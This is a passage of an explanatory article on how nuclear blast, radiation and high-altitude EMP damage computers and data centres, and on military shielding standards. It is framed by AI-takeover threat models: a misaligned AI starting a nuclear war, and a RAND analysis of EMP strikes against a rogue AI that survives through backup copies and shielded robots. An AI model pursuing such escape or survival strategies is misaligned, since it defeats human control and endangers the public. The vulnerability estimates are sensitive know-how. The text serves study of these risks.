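# Hardening computing facilities against blast, radiation and electromagnetic pulse

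## What a nuclear explosion does to computers

A hardened computing facility is a site designed and tested to keep its computers working through stated levels of blast, radiation or electromagnetic pulse. Armed forces build such sites so they can still command and communicate during a nuclear war, and some companies sell space for servers in old bunkers and mines.

The subject bears on AI safety through one scenario, in which a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, starts a nuclear war. A war that destroyed every computer would destroy the AI too, so the scenario's plausibility depends partly on how many machines would survive and what they could run. Estimating how many would survive requires knowing how a nuclear explosion damages computers, at what distances, and what protects them.

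Engineers distinguish between upset, which a restart fixes, and damage, which is permanent. A memory circuit flipping from one state to the other is upset, and a burnt-out transistor is damage. According to *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, a chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's standard handbook on nuclear weapons (1977), upset takes a few orders of magnitude less pulse energy than damage. Upset can still put equipment out of use for several hours, and at an unattended site a person or another machine has to restart it.

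### Blast and ground shock

The fireball of a burst near the ground pushes out a wave of compressed air. Overpressure is the air pressure in this wave above the normal level, measured in pounds per square inch (psi) or kilopascals. A car tyre holds about 32 psi (220 kilopascals), but buildings fail at much less because the pressure acts on whole walls at once. An overpressure of 2 psi puts about two and a half tonnes on an ordinary door. Glasstone and Dolan place the 2 psi line 8 miles (13 km) from a 1-megaton explosion, and the wave takes about half a minute to travel that far. A violent wind follows the pressure front and can strip a building from its foundation. A weaker suction then draws air back towards the burst.

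*Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects* (US Department of Defense, 2020) divides the area around an explosion into three damage zones. In the severe zone, which extends about half a mile from a 10-kiloton weapon and slightly more than 2 miles from a 1-megaton weapon, almost all buildings collapse. Moderate damage extends to about 1 mile and 4 miles respectively, and light damage to about 3 miles and 12 miles. A computer in a collapsed building is beyond repair. Farther out, the racks may survive while power lines and rooftop cooling are destroyed. Fire damage can extend even farther, because heat from the fireball weakens more slowly with distance than blast does.

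The main threat to an underground site is the shock that travels through soil and rock. The Department of Defense estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a 1-kiloton explosion on the surface can destroy an underground facility a few tens of metres down, and a 1-megaton explosion can destroy the same facility at a few hundred metres. A warhead that burrows a few metres into the earth before exploding can destroy a facility two to five times deeper, because the ground traps energy that would otherwise go upwards. A low air burst spreads the most blast across the surface but does not directly threaten a deep structure.

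Shock can also disable a site without crushing the chamber, by collapsing the entrances and breaking the communication lines. The computers inside would then still have their own fuel but no connection to the outside. *Nuclear Weapons Effects Technology* (1998), a US military survey, treats blast and shock as virtually the only effective means of destroying bunkers and missile silos. That judgement concerns the structure, and the electronics inside can fail even if the structure survives.

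### Gamma rays, neutrons and fallout

Gamma rays and neutrons from the explosion reach a machine before the blast does. Nearly all the neutrons appear within a fraction of a second. The gamma rays last longer, but after about a minute the fireball has risen too high for its radiation to matter on the ground.

Dose is the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of material. One gray is one joule per kilogram, and one rad is a hundredth of a gray. A hospital CT scan delivers roughly 1 rad. About 450 rad, received within a day, kills half the people exposed even with medical help. A chip's total ionising dose is the sum of the doses it absorbs over its life.

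Glasstone and Dolan's chapter *Initial Nuclear Radiation* explains that gamma rays and fast neutrons affect electronics differently. Gamma rays free electrons inside the semiconductor, which creates stray currents throughout a circuit. The size of these currents depends on the dose rate, measured in rads per second. They usually cause upset, although a stray current in one part can burn out another. Fast neutrons knock atoms out of place in the crystal, often permanently. The damage depends on how many neutrons cross each square centimetre. Some transistors become useless after 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, while others still work after 10¹⁵. A high total dose of gamma rays also does lasting harm. The metal-oxide transistors of the 1970s, an early form of those in today's processors, began to drift at about 10,000 rad, and Glasstone and Dolan expected better manufacturing to raise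 the limit to a million rad. The limits of modern chips depend on their design.

Blast is usually the greater threat to an ordinary building near a large weapon, but radiation from a small one can ruin electronics beyond the reach of the air blast, according to the Department of Defense. Heavy material shields against this radiation. Glasstone and Dolan estimate that three feet of earth lets through 0.2 to 0.4% of the gamma dose and at most 1% of the neutron dose, whereas the upper floors of an apartment block let through 80% or more of both. A foot of concrete cuts the neutrons from a thermonuclear weapon about tenfold, and two feet cuts them about a hundredfold.

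Fallout arrives later. When the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil, thousands of tons even at 1 kiloton, and the radioactive dust comes down around the burst and downwind and stays hazardous for weeks. An explosion high enough to keep the fireball off the ground produces very little fallout. Chips can withstand more of this radiation than people can. Those 1970s transistors began to drift at about twenty times the dose that kills half of a human population. The practical problem for a computing site is that technicians and fuel trucks cannot safely reach it for weeks.

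### The pulse from a high-altitude burst

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electric and magnetic field that drives damaging currents into wires and circuits. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) says that a radio broadcast might produce a thousandth of a volt in an antenna, while an EMP might produce thousands of volts. Every nuclear explosion produces an EMP. Engineers worry most about high-altitude EMP (HEMP), the pulse from an explosion above the atmosphere, because it reaches a wide area without any blast on the ground. HEMP has three parts, called E1, E2 and E3.

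E1 starts with gamma rays, which carry about 0.3% of a bomb's energy. Those heading downwards from a burst in space meet hardly any air until they are about 30 km above the ground. There they knock electrons out of air molecules, a process called Compton scattering. A typical freed electron travels in the gamma ray's direction at 94% of the speed of light. The Earth's magnetic field bends its path into an arc with a radius of 85 metres, but collisions stop the electron after about 170 metres, a third of the way round the circle. Vast numbers of electrons make this turn in step, and together they radiate like the current in a transmitting antenna. The physicist Conrad Longmire worked out this explanation in 1964, and *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016) retraces it.

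*The electro-magnetic pulse produced by a nuclear bomb explosion* (Steinberger, 2006) points out that electrons moving straight down form a downward current, which sends no wave downwards. Only the sideways motion that the magnetic field adds can send a wave in that direction.

The pulse is very short because the electrons nearly keep pace with their own radiation. What an electron emits during a brief time t, at the start of its flight, reaches an observer below squeezed into

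T = (1 − v/c) t,

where v is the electron's speed and c the speed of light. At v = 0.94c the squeeze is about seventeenfold. The field on the ground peaks after around 10 nanoseconds and has gone within about a microsecond.

Longmire's simplified model also gives a strength for the field:

E = ½ Z₀ e v N.

Here Z₀ is the impedance of empty space (377 ohms), e is the charge of an electron and N is the number of gamma rays crossing each square metre. With N at 2.3 × 10¹³, the result is about 200,000 volts per metre. The fields in the 1962 tests were weaker, at tens of thousands of volts per metre. The model treats the layer of air as a thin insulating sheet, but each fast electron frees tens of thousands of slow ones, as *The Karzas-Latter-Seiler Model of a High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (2024) describes. These slow electrons make the air conduct, and the resulting currents oppose the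 field, which probably explains much of the difference.

The figure most often quoted for the pulse's strength is 50,000 volts per metre, the peak of a waveform that Bell Laboratories researchers published in 1975. This may be somewhat high. *Radiative Reactions and Coherence Modeling in the High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* raises the possibility that the pulse slows the electrons that produce it, and that earlier models left this out.

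Shielding effectiveness, measured in decibels (dB), is how much an enclosure weakens such a field. Every 20 dB reduces the field strength by a factor of ten, so an 80 dB shield would reduce a field of 50,000 volts per metre outside to 5 volts per metre inside, a factor of 10,000.

E1 travels in straight lines as far as the horizon seen from the burst, so a higher burst reaches farther. Glasstone and Dolan calculate a radius of 695 miles (about 1,100 km) for a burst 62 miles up and 1,370 miles (2,200 km) for one at 249 miles. A burst at the greater height over Oklahoma would cover the whole continental United States. If the weapon yields a few hundred kilotons or more, the field exceeds half its maximum over most of the area.

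An electromagnetic pulse does not necessarily destroy all the equipment in the area it covers. In *Electromagnetic Pulse*, the US cyber agency CISA expects that an attacker with basic nuclear weapons and missiles could disrupt a region but would be unlikely to wreck the electric grid across the continent. It does not rule out widespread harm from a country with advanced weapons.

The electromagnetic pulse enters a computer by two routes, which Luzetsky (2025), in *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure*, calls the conducted and the radiated threat. In the first, power and data cables act as antennas and carry a surge into the equipment connected to them. In the second, the field acts directly on circuit boards. Either route can cause upset or damage, and which occurs depends on the equipment, especially the length of wire attached to it.

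E2 comes from gamma rays that arrive late because they scattered on the way, with a contribution from neutrons. It lasts from about a microsecond to a second, and its peak is several hundred times weaker than that of E1. It resembles the pulse from lightning, and ordinary lightning protection generally works against it, but E1 comes first and may already have destroyed that protection.

E3 instead comes from two slow disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field. In the first 1 to 10 seconds, the expanding ball of charged bomb debris pushes the field aside. Then, for up to about five minutes, a patch of heated, conducting air rises through the field and acts as a dynamo. The resulting slow change in the field at the ground drives currents through long power lines. The WBDG, an online guide to building design, puts these currents at hundreds to thousands of amperes, enough to overheat and ruin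 large transformers. The wiring inside a server rack is far too short to collect much E3, but the rack loses its mains supply, perhaps for as long as it takes to replace the transformers.

### Starfish Prime

The best-known evidence comes from Starfish Prime, a test in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific at about 11 pm Hawaiian time on 8 July 1962. In Hawaii, about 1,445 km away, street lights went out, burglar alarms rang and circuit breakers opened. Kauai lost its communications with the other islands (Boatman, 2022, *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*).

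People have since cited the street lights both as proof of the danger and as proof that it is small. In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, Vittitoe (1989) examined the wiring. About 30 strings of lights failed on Oahu, some 300 lamps or roughly 1% of the lights there, whereas a severe storm typically took out about four strings. In every case the part that failed was a small disk-shaped fuse at the transformer feeding the string, which a workman could repair in about five minutes. One rival theory was that the flash had triggered the photocells that switched the lights, but those photocells had a built-in delay of at least several seconds, and an engineer on a hillside that night noticed no lights going out.

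Vittitoe took the field at Honolulu to be 5,600 volts per metre, about a ninth of the usual 50,000. He calculated that this was just enough to break down the fuses where the wires lay at a favourable angle to the burst, which fits the failure of only a few strings that night. He concluded that the pulse was responsible. The failures are poor evidence either way of how a data centre would fare, because the field was weak compared with what a burst over the central United States could produce, and Glasstone and Dolan rank the affected equipment among the least susceptible and computers near the other end of the scale.

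The test did more harm to satellites, damaging at least a third of the 24 then in orbit. The explosion released high-energy electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in an artificial radiation belt. The damage occurred gradually as satellites passed through the belt and their radiation dose built up. Gombosi and colleagues report that electrons in parts of the belt persisted for several years.

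An explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse in any satellite within view of it. X-rays knock electrons out of the satellite's surfaces, and these electrons set up strong fields and currents inside the satellite that can upset or damage its electronics. Shielding against outside fields does not prevent this, because the pulse starts in the satellite's own materials.

### Near a ground burst

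An explosion at ground level produces a pulse somewhat differently from one at high altitude. The soil absorbs the gamma rays that go down, while those going outwards and upwards drive electrons through the air, and the electrons flow back through the ground. The resulting fields are 10 to 100 times stronger than those under a high-altitude burst, but only within some 2 to 5 miles, and they fade quickly beyond that. FEMA's *Attack Environment Manual* (1987) notes that where this pulse exceeds the high-altitude one, blast, heat or radiation usually causes the destruction anyway. In a structure strong enough to withstand all three, such as a command bunker close to the burst, the local pulse can determine whether the computers still work. *Nuclear Matters* (2008), a Pentagon handbook, singles out such structurally hard systems.

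### Why protection against one effect does not carry over

Earth and concrete weaken blast, gamma rays and neutrons, but few other measures protect against several effects. A metal box with thin walls can keep out E1. Luzetsky, for example, compares new shielding materials with an aluminium enclosure an eighth of an inch (3 mm) thick. Walls like that would buckle under a strong blast wave and barely weaken gamma rays, which can also knock electrons out of the metal and start a new pulse inside the box.

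A deep tunnel has the opposite weakness. Hundreds of metres of rock stop the radiation and most of the blast, and absorb the high-frequency part of a pulse. But the computers need electricity, and a power cable from the surface carries the surge inside. Optical fibre does not pick up a pulse, so using it protects the data lines, but the power supply, metal pipes and doors still need protection.

The engineers who hardened the US long-distance telephone network buried the cables and the main switching centres. They evidently did not trust depth alone, since they also enclosed each of those centres in metal and bonded every incoming pipe and cable sheath to the shield, or fitted a filter where they could not.

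Testing each effect requires its own simulators and computer codes, according to *Nuclear Weapons Effects Technology*, and few simulators can reproduce more than one effect. A site that has passed a pulse test may therefore never have been tested for shock. The effects can also interact. Heat can weaken a structure before the blast wave reaches it, or damage the components meant to stop the pulse. Only a full-scale nuclear explosion produces all the effects at once, and the United States ended its nuclear tests in 1992.

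## An unprotected AI data centre under a high-altitude pulse

Hardening is worthwhile only if ordinary data centres would fail without it. An AI data centre is one or more large buildings full of servers containing accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs made for the arithmetic of AI models. The servers depend on pumps and chillers to carry away heat, switches and cables to link them, and a grid connection backed up by standby generators. A high-altitude pulse would leave the buildings standing, but it could stop the computing by disabling any of these systems.

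*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, examines whether the United States could stop a rogue AI by exploding nuclear weapons in space. In its scenario, the AI has spread across the world's computers, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. The outcome would depend on whether ordinary computers survived the electromagnetic pulse, as it would if an AI started a nuclear war.

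### From the field to the chip

In Vermeer's analysis, E1, the nanosecond pulse, does the damage, and E3's harm to the power grid is mainly a drawback of the attack. Vermeer assumes the usual peak field of 50,000 volts per metre. A bigger bomb would add little, because the field levels off at about that strength. Multiplying the field by the length of a short wire gives a rough upper estimate of the voltage in it. A 1 cm wire could therefore pick up to about 500 volts, which might permanently damage a small component connected to it.

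Most of these numbers come from *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), which the engineering company Metatech prepared for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The E1 pulse carries little energy, about 0.115 joules per square metre. A 10-kilowatt FM radio station a mile away delivers as much in about three minutes, but E1 delivers it in tens of nanoseconds, before a tiny circuit element can shed the heat.

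Savage and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately crude calculation. In 10 nanoseconds, heat spreads less than 2 micrometres through silicon. If all the energy that crosses a square metre in that time went into one spot of that size, the temperature would rise by hundreds of millions of degrees. No real circuit would concentrate the energy so perfectly, but a tiny fraction of it would be enough to melt the spot, because silicon melts at well under 2,000°C.

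The pulse may also open an unintended path across a computer's power supply, and current from the supply then burns out whatever lies along that path. For this reason, Savage and colleagues recommend testing equipment with the power on. An AI server draws far more power than a desktop computer, so this kind of damage could matter more in a data centre than in the older tests.

According to Vermeer, a windowless building with metal siding provides 20 dB of shielding, which would cut the voltage on a 1 cm conductor from 500 to 50 volts. Masonry and concrete provide less. Many devices also have some built-in protection against static electricity, though the amount varies widely. Vermeer thinks that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded by their materials and design.

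The 20 dB figure describes a type of building, and a real data centre may do better or worse. Savage and colleagues generally worry less about the thickness of a metal wall than about its gaps and the conductors that pass through it. Data centres have many gaps, such as doors and air vents, and many conductors, such as pipes and power cables.

### Vermeer's four assumptions

Vermeer concludes that the attack could work only if four assumptions hold. The pulse would have to damage or disrupt enough equipment on the ground, and the United States would need enough suitable weapons and the vehicles to deliver them. The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people, but people would lose the electricity, communications and computers they needed to fight back, while an AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover. Other nuclear powers would have to hold back from retaliating,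 although the attack would look exactly like a first strike.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold, especially for a worldwide attack, and that a HEMP may not be a viable way to counter a rogue AI. If the authorities know which sites the AI is using, cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better.

The effect of the pulse on a data centre caught in a war would depend on how strong the field was at the site and how the equipment responded. Retaliation and harm to the public matter to a government deciding whether to attack.

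### How many bursts it would take

The field is strong over only a small part of the area a burst exposes. Savage and colleagues map the field for a typical weapon 75 km above the central United States. It is strongest in a crescent south of the burst, so engineers call such a map a smile diagram. The field is weak just north of the burst, where the gamma rays travel along the Earth's magnetic field and the electrons they knock loose hardly turn. The burst exposes 2.97 million square kilometres, but the peak field averaged over that area is only 10.4% of the maximum, or about 5,200 volts per metre if the maximum is 50,000.

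Vermeer estimates from the same report that one burst would produce more than 75% of the peak field, or 37,500 volts per metre, over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States covers 8.0 million square kilometres, so dividing the areas gives 80 bursts, within Vermeer's range of 50 to 100. Full coverage would probably take at least 100. Even circular areas would have to overlap to leave no gaps, which raises the total by about a fifth to 97, and crescents fit together less neatly than circles. Fifty bursts would be enough only if each covered at least 160,000 square kilometres.

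For a global attack, Vermeer supposes that the bursts must cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land, or 15 million square kilometres. That would take 150 bursts, before allowing for overlap. Each burst also ionises the air, which must recover before the next one, and how long that would take is unknown.

The tenth is a notional figure, and data centres cluster. A circle of 100,000 square kilometres is about 360 km across, so one burst could cover all of Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer cites an estimate that the county's data centres carried 50 to 70% of internet traffic in 2016, and accepts that the United States could probably find enough weapons for a short list of such targets.

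The number of bursts needed depends most on the field strength at which data centres fail. A handful could affect much of the United States if 5,000 volts per metre were enough, but it would take 80 or more if data centres failed only above 37,500. The maps of field strength are also uncertain. Glasstone and Dolan say the field from larger weapons is more than half its maximum over most of the area, while Savage and colleagues calculate an average of only 10% of the maximum. They may have assumed different weapons and burst heights. If Glasstone and Dolan are closer to the truth, Vermeer's burst counts are too high.

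### Tests on computers and control equipment

Engineers can reproduce much of E1 in a laboratory, so Vermeer is too pessimistic in holding that nobody can know the effects without setting off a real pulse. They need such tests because, according to Savage and colleagues, calculations of the level at which a system will break are often off by more than a factor of ten.

The most alarming results appear in *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008), a report by the EMP Commission, which Congress created to assess the threat of a pulse attack. In a government simulator, the commission exposed working control systems and their cables together to a simulated pulse. The systems were of the kinds that run power stations, pipelines and factories, and all of them failed.

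The failures varied widely. A device might work less well through one port, suffer physical damage at another and show no effect at a third. Some units began reporting incorrect readings. Ethernet cables, the ordinary copper cables of computer networks, were an important route for the pulse into equipment. From measurements on a 25-foot cable, the EMP Commission calculated that a 200-foot one would pick up about seven times as much current, giving surges of roughly 100 to 700 amperes on typical cables. The failures occurred towards the lower end of that range. The simulator did not reproduce every feature of a real pulse, so applying the results to a real attack takes some judgement.

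Metatech used a different method in tests for the commission in about 2003. Its engineers connected a pulse generator to one port of a running device, sent in a surge, checked for faults and raised the voltage step by step. The surge rose in 5 nanoseconds and lasted about 50. They tried positive and negative pulses, since a device may withstand one and fail under the other. Savage and colleagues report these levels:

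| Equipment and port | Upset | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC, network ports | 4,500–5,000 V | none reported |
| Desktop PC, serial port | none reported | 750 V |
| Desktop PC, telephone modem | none up to 8,000 V | none up to 8,000 V |
| Eight-port Ethernet switch | 2,000–2,500 V | none reported |
| Fisher industrial controller, Ethernet port | 3,000 V | 4,500 V |
| Fisher industrial controller, analogue output | growing inaccuracy | 1,000 V |
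| Allen-Bradley industrial controller, Ethernet port | none reported | 7,000 V |
| Modern electronic relay, serial port | 3,200 V | none up to the test limit |
| Older electromechanical relays | none up to 8,000 V | none up to 8,000 V |

The exact numbers are uncertain, because elsewhere in the same report Savage and colleagues put the lowest damage level at about 500 volts for the PC and 600 for one make of controller. The discrepancy may arise because the generator's nominal voltage is higher than the voltage that actually develops at the port. Much longer pulses, lasting 50 microseconds, did damage at lower levels. At a nominal 1,200 volts, one blew up a resistor behind an Ethernet port in a control unit that had withstood the fast pulse.

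Real equipment might fail at lower voltages than these, because a real pulse would hit all the ports at once, the engineers could not check every function after every test pulse, and age may weaken a device without anyone noticing. But a small spark at a connector sometimes protects the circuits behind it by diverting the surge.

Savage and colleagues also calculated the voltages that cables would pick up, averaged over random positions and directions within the exposed area. A 100-metre overhead line would typically receive about 2,000 volts from a burst at 170 km and 6,000 from one at 50 km. A 10-metre cable lying on the ground would typically receive 130 volts from a burst at 170 km and 350 from one at 75 km. About 1% of cables on or just under the ground would receive around 10,000 volts. Earlier tests on telephone exchanges indicated 1,000 to 10,000 volts on cables inside buildings.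 These ranges overlap the failure levels in the table, so some devices would fail while identical ones nearby kept working.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has developed a fuller method for substations, described in its *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* (2020). Engineers inject surges into equipment and expose it to fields of up to 50,000 volts per metre at an outdoor site in Charlotte, North Carolina. They measure how well real control buildings keep the field out, then model the whole site to calculate the surge each device would receive. If a device would receive a larger surge than it withstood in the laboratory, they expect it to fail. They repeat the assessment for outside fields of 25,000 and 50,000 volts per metre to bracket the possible effects.

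The work confirmed that E1 could damage or disrupt substation electronics such as digital relays, which detect faults and trip circuit breakers. It also led to a remedy that the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy installed, a control system with shielded enclosures linked by optical fibre. The system withstood the 50,000-volt-per-metre pulse in EPRI's tests. Engineers could test a row of AI servers in the same way, which would remove much of the uncertainty that Vermeer regards as permanent.

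### Servers, cooling and network links

Of these devices, the PC and the Ethernet switch are the most similar to data centre equipment, but they are more than twenty years old and neither contained an accelerator. Savage and colleagues expect E1 to be more of a threat to newer chips because they have smaller parts and run at lower voltages. However, servers sit in metal cases inside metal racks, and their internal wiring is short.

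As a rough estimate, with 50,000 volts per metre outside and 20 dB of shielding, a one-metre copper cable inside the building would pick up at most about 5,000 volts. That is around the level at which the PC's network ports stopped working until someone rebooted it, and twice the level that upset the switch. At the average field for a 75 km burst, the same cable would pick up about 500 volts, which is less than almost every failure level in the table. Where the field is close to its maximum, many servers would probably crash and some would be permanently damaged. Across most of the exposed area, the servers might well keep running, provided surges from outdoor cables did not reach them.

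Cooling looks more fragile. In many plants, the pumps and valves are run by programmable controllers, small industrial computers that also read sensors. Savage and colleagues found damage in two models, both of which had plastic cases and poorly protected ports. Wires to sensors and motors can be long, and some of the cooling equipment stands outdoors.

A damaged controller may also keep running while giving wrong values. In the tests, one controller model's output became less accurate as the voltage rose, and another's input had digits that stuck permanently. A cooling plant with such a controller could let the servers overheat without raising an alarm. The servers would normally slow down or switch off before being damaged, so the accelerators could survive while the data centre did no useful work.

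Even weak interference can disrupt this kind of equipment. In November 1999, a water authority and a gas and electricity company in San Diego lost remote control of critical valves, and technicians had to go out and operate them by hand. According to the EMP Commission, radar from a ship 25 miles offshore had interfered with the wireless links to the valves without destroying anything.

The network could fail separately from the servers. In Metatech's test, a pulse into one port of an Ethernet switch stopped all eight ports, and only cycling the power restored them. AI data centres often spread large models across many servers, so a failed switch can idle undamaged accelerators. Fibre links are safer than copper cables between rows of racks, although the electronics at each end of a fibre can still fail. The longest copper cables may be those used to manage cooling and power equipment.

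A power company's control centre may be the nearest comparison for a whole AI data centre. Savage and colleagues describe it as a distributed computer facility with many communications lines entering and leaving. They judge that most of its computers have less built-in protection than substation equipment, and that a control centre below ground would fare much better than one in a high-rise. An AI data centre has far more machines, but its weak points are probably also the cables and the devices at their ends.

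### The grid supply

A data centre whose servers survive can still lose its electricity, because E1 threatens both the grid's electronics and local power lines. Savage and colleagues calculate that a single burst 170 km above Ohio would expose 1,765 high-voltage substations, about 83% of those in the United States. E1 could also induce 200,000 to 400,000 volts on local power lines across wide regions. At those voltages the insulators that hold up the wires can flash over, meaning a spark jumps across them and causes a short circuit. When Russian engineers tested six insulators with the power on, the current that followed the spark destroyed one and degraded nearly all the others. The sample was tiny and the insulators were Russian, so the test is weak evidence of how many would fail in the United States.

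Transformers on local lines seem easier to protect. In American tests on 19 of them, failures occurred at between 264,000 and 304,000 volts without lightning arresters, but none occurred with arresters fitted, even at a million volts. Arresters mounted in the ordinary way, with a long wire, may be less effective against so fast a pulse.

Experts disagree about how long a blackout would last. The EMP Commission warned that losing key components could leave large parts of the grid out of service for months to a year or more, with catastrophic consequences and many deaths. EPRI (2019) reached a milder conclusion after a three-year study that used scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Power Magazine reported that the study found a regional collapse was possible but did not support predictions of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years.

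The disagreement is mainly about the large transformers on long-distance lines, which could take years to replace. EPRI found that E3 alone could black out several states but would end too soon to overheat many transformers. E1 could slow the recovery considerably by damaging the electronics that operators need to restart the system.

Critics objected to the study's scope and methods. *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing from EEI, the utilities' trade association, notes that the study considered a single burst, whereas an enemy might use several. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) commended the institute's work but warned that relying on its methods and conclusions would leave the grid without effective protection. The task force brought together nearly 200 people from the military, government, universities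 and industry, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). Radasky and Pry, who both contributed to the commission's work, still held the graver view in *Blackout Warfare* (2021), under headings such as "HEMP attack is easy" and "Any nuke will do".

Neither side is disinterested. Utilities supported the EPRI study and would have to pay for much of the protection. The commission's case rests partly on tests by Metatech, and Radasky helped write both the Metatech report and *Blackout Warfare*, so these three sources do not independently confirm one another.

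EPRI's evidence on the transmission grid is more recent and comes from a more systematic programme, so its doubts that a single burst would cause a long nationwide blackout are credible. But EPRI later acknowledged that its earlier work had modelled only a single cable or overhead line, whereas it can now model a whole substation. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI researcher Randy Horton cautioned that the study had covered only the transmission system, while a real pulse "would hit everything". Studies of power stations and local lines were still to come.

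Both sides expect data centres in the affected region to lose grid power and depend on standby generators, which may also be vulnerable. Savage and colleagues note that the Soviet high-altitude tests of 1962, which took place over land, unlike the American ones, damaged diesel generators. Generators that started would run until the fuel on site was gone. Trucks could bring more from outside a regional blackout, but in the long blackout that the EMP Commission feared, the fuel suppliers would have no electricity either.

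## A building shielded to the US military standard

The owner of a data centre could prevent most of these failures by building the computer hall inside a closed metal box. The US armed forces have protected command centres and satellite ground stations this way since the 1980s. Their requirements are in the Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), which engineers usually call MIL-STD-188-125-1. C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence. The standard is for sites that warn of an attack or direct the response, where a crash lasting seconds could be as bad as permanent damage. The department encourages other owners to use it too.

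The standard covers only HEMP, not blast or fallout. *Nuclear Environments and Effects Standards* (Scott and Rooney, 2018) lists separate military standards for other nuclear environments.

Part 2, the Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1999), covers transportable systems. MIL-STD-2169 defines the pulse and is secret, so a private builder can read the pass criteria but not the definition they are based on. A handbook, MIL-HDBK-423, explains how to design, build and maintain a shielded site, but the Pentagon controls its distribution, according to EverySpec's *MIL-HDBK-423, Military Handbook* (1993), an entry in an online library of military documents.

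The Pentagon revised part 1 in 2021. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities Performing Critical, Time-Urgent Missions* (2021), dates Revision A to 31 March, while Standards.ie's entry under the same title (2021) gives 1 July. Three years earlier, Scott and Rooney had outlined changes that presumably went into the revision, including a new appendix on small shielded enclosures, different acceptance tests, and adjustments to the layout of the barrier and a few pass marks. GlobalSpec labels the revision "CONT.DIST", which seems to mean controlled distribution. The detailed public figures are still those of 1998, and some may be out of date.

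### Why one shield goes around everything

From the 1960s to the 1980s, military engineers disagreed about where to put the protection (Baker, 2016, *Evolution and Rationale for United States Department of Defense Electromagnetic Pulse Protection*). Some wanted to test a finished system and protect only the equipment that failed, which cost less at the start. Others wanted to shield the whole system from the beginning, which cost more but allowed ordinary commercial equipment to be used inside the shield.

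The first approach depended on predictions that engineers could not make reliably. They knew the field outside a system and could measure in a laboratory the voltage that destroyed a component. But up to six layers of walls, cabinets, cables and circuit boards separated the component from the field, and the current that reached it depended on details too trivial to appear in any drawing. Baker reports that analysis before a test seldom predicted the failures that occurred. Replacing a part could also change the result.

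Two reviews, by the Defense Science Board in 1979–80 and the National Research Council in 1982–84, favoured the outer shield, though the council accepted shielding individual boxes if they were connected only by optical fibre. Baker led the Pentagon programme that produced the standard, so he has a stake in defending it. His main argument is still convincing, because Savage and colleagues also found such calculations unreliable.

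The Department of Defense states that equipment inside the barrier needs no special resistance to a pulse. An owner could therefore install unmodified commercial accelerators and replace them with newer models a few years later, without analyzing what each new chip can withstand.

A rough calculation supports this. With 5 volts per metre left inside an 80 dB shield, a one-metre cable would pick up about 5 volts at most. Manufacturers already test commercial equipment against fast surges of about 500 volts on data lines and 1,000 volts on power lines, according to *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from CISA's National Coordinating Center for Communications. If a machine inside the shield fails during the final tests, the builder has to give it its own extra protection.

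### Walls and doors

Suppose a builder applies the 1998 requirements to a hall 60 metres long, 30 metres wide and 6 metres high. The shield has to cover the floor as well as the walls and roof, so its area is 4,680 square metres. The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends welded steel 3 to 6 mm thick, which provides at least 80 dB. This hall would need 110 to 220 tonnes of steel. Copper would also work, but steel is stronger and shields better at low frequencies. Wire mesh shields less well and is hard to join properly to pipes and cable conduits.

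The required shielding effectiveness varies with frequency and is generally 80 dB up to 1 gigahertz (GHz, a billion cycles a second). Welders close the seams between the sheets, and inspectors should check the joints during the work.

Every door, pipe, duct or cable through the shield is a point of entry, and the builder has to keep these to a minimum. The Department of Defense's design aims are fewer than 20 pipes and fewer than 10 ventilation openings. Long cables and pipes should all come in at one place, as far as possible from the doors and air vents, so that the currents they collect outdoors reach the shield well away from the openings most likely to leak.

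Each entrance has two shielded doors, and an interlock keeps at least one of them closed, except in an emergency evacuation, so that people can pass through without opening a gap in the shield. The doors can stand at opposite ends of a small metal vestibule or in a long metal corridor. A corridor has to be at least five times as long as the diagonal of its cross-section, so one that is 1.2 metres wide and 2.1 metres high must be at least about 12 metres long. The corridor blocks frequencies below about 50 megahertz, and the doors block the higher ones.

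### Pipes and air ducts

Pipes and air ducts rely on the same principle as the corridor. A radio wave can travel along a metal tube only if its frequency is above a certain value, called the cutoff. At lower frequencies the field dies away exponentially along the tube, so the tube can carry air or water while blocking the pulse. Engineers call a tube used this way a waveguide below cutoff.

For a round pipe full of air, the cutoff frequency is

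f_c = 1.841 c / (π d),

where c is the speed of light and d is the inside diameter. The number 1.841 comes from the simplest pattern of waves that fits inside a circle. The Department of Defense requires a cutoff of at least 1.5 GHz. Solving for the diameter gives

d = 1.841 × (3 × 10⁸) / (π × 1.5 × 10⁹) = 0.117 metres.

A pipe can therefore be up to 11.7 cm wide. It also has to be long enough to provide 80 dB at 1 GHz. Below the cutoff, a pipe of length L weakens a field of frequency f by

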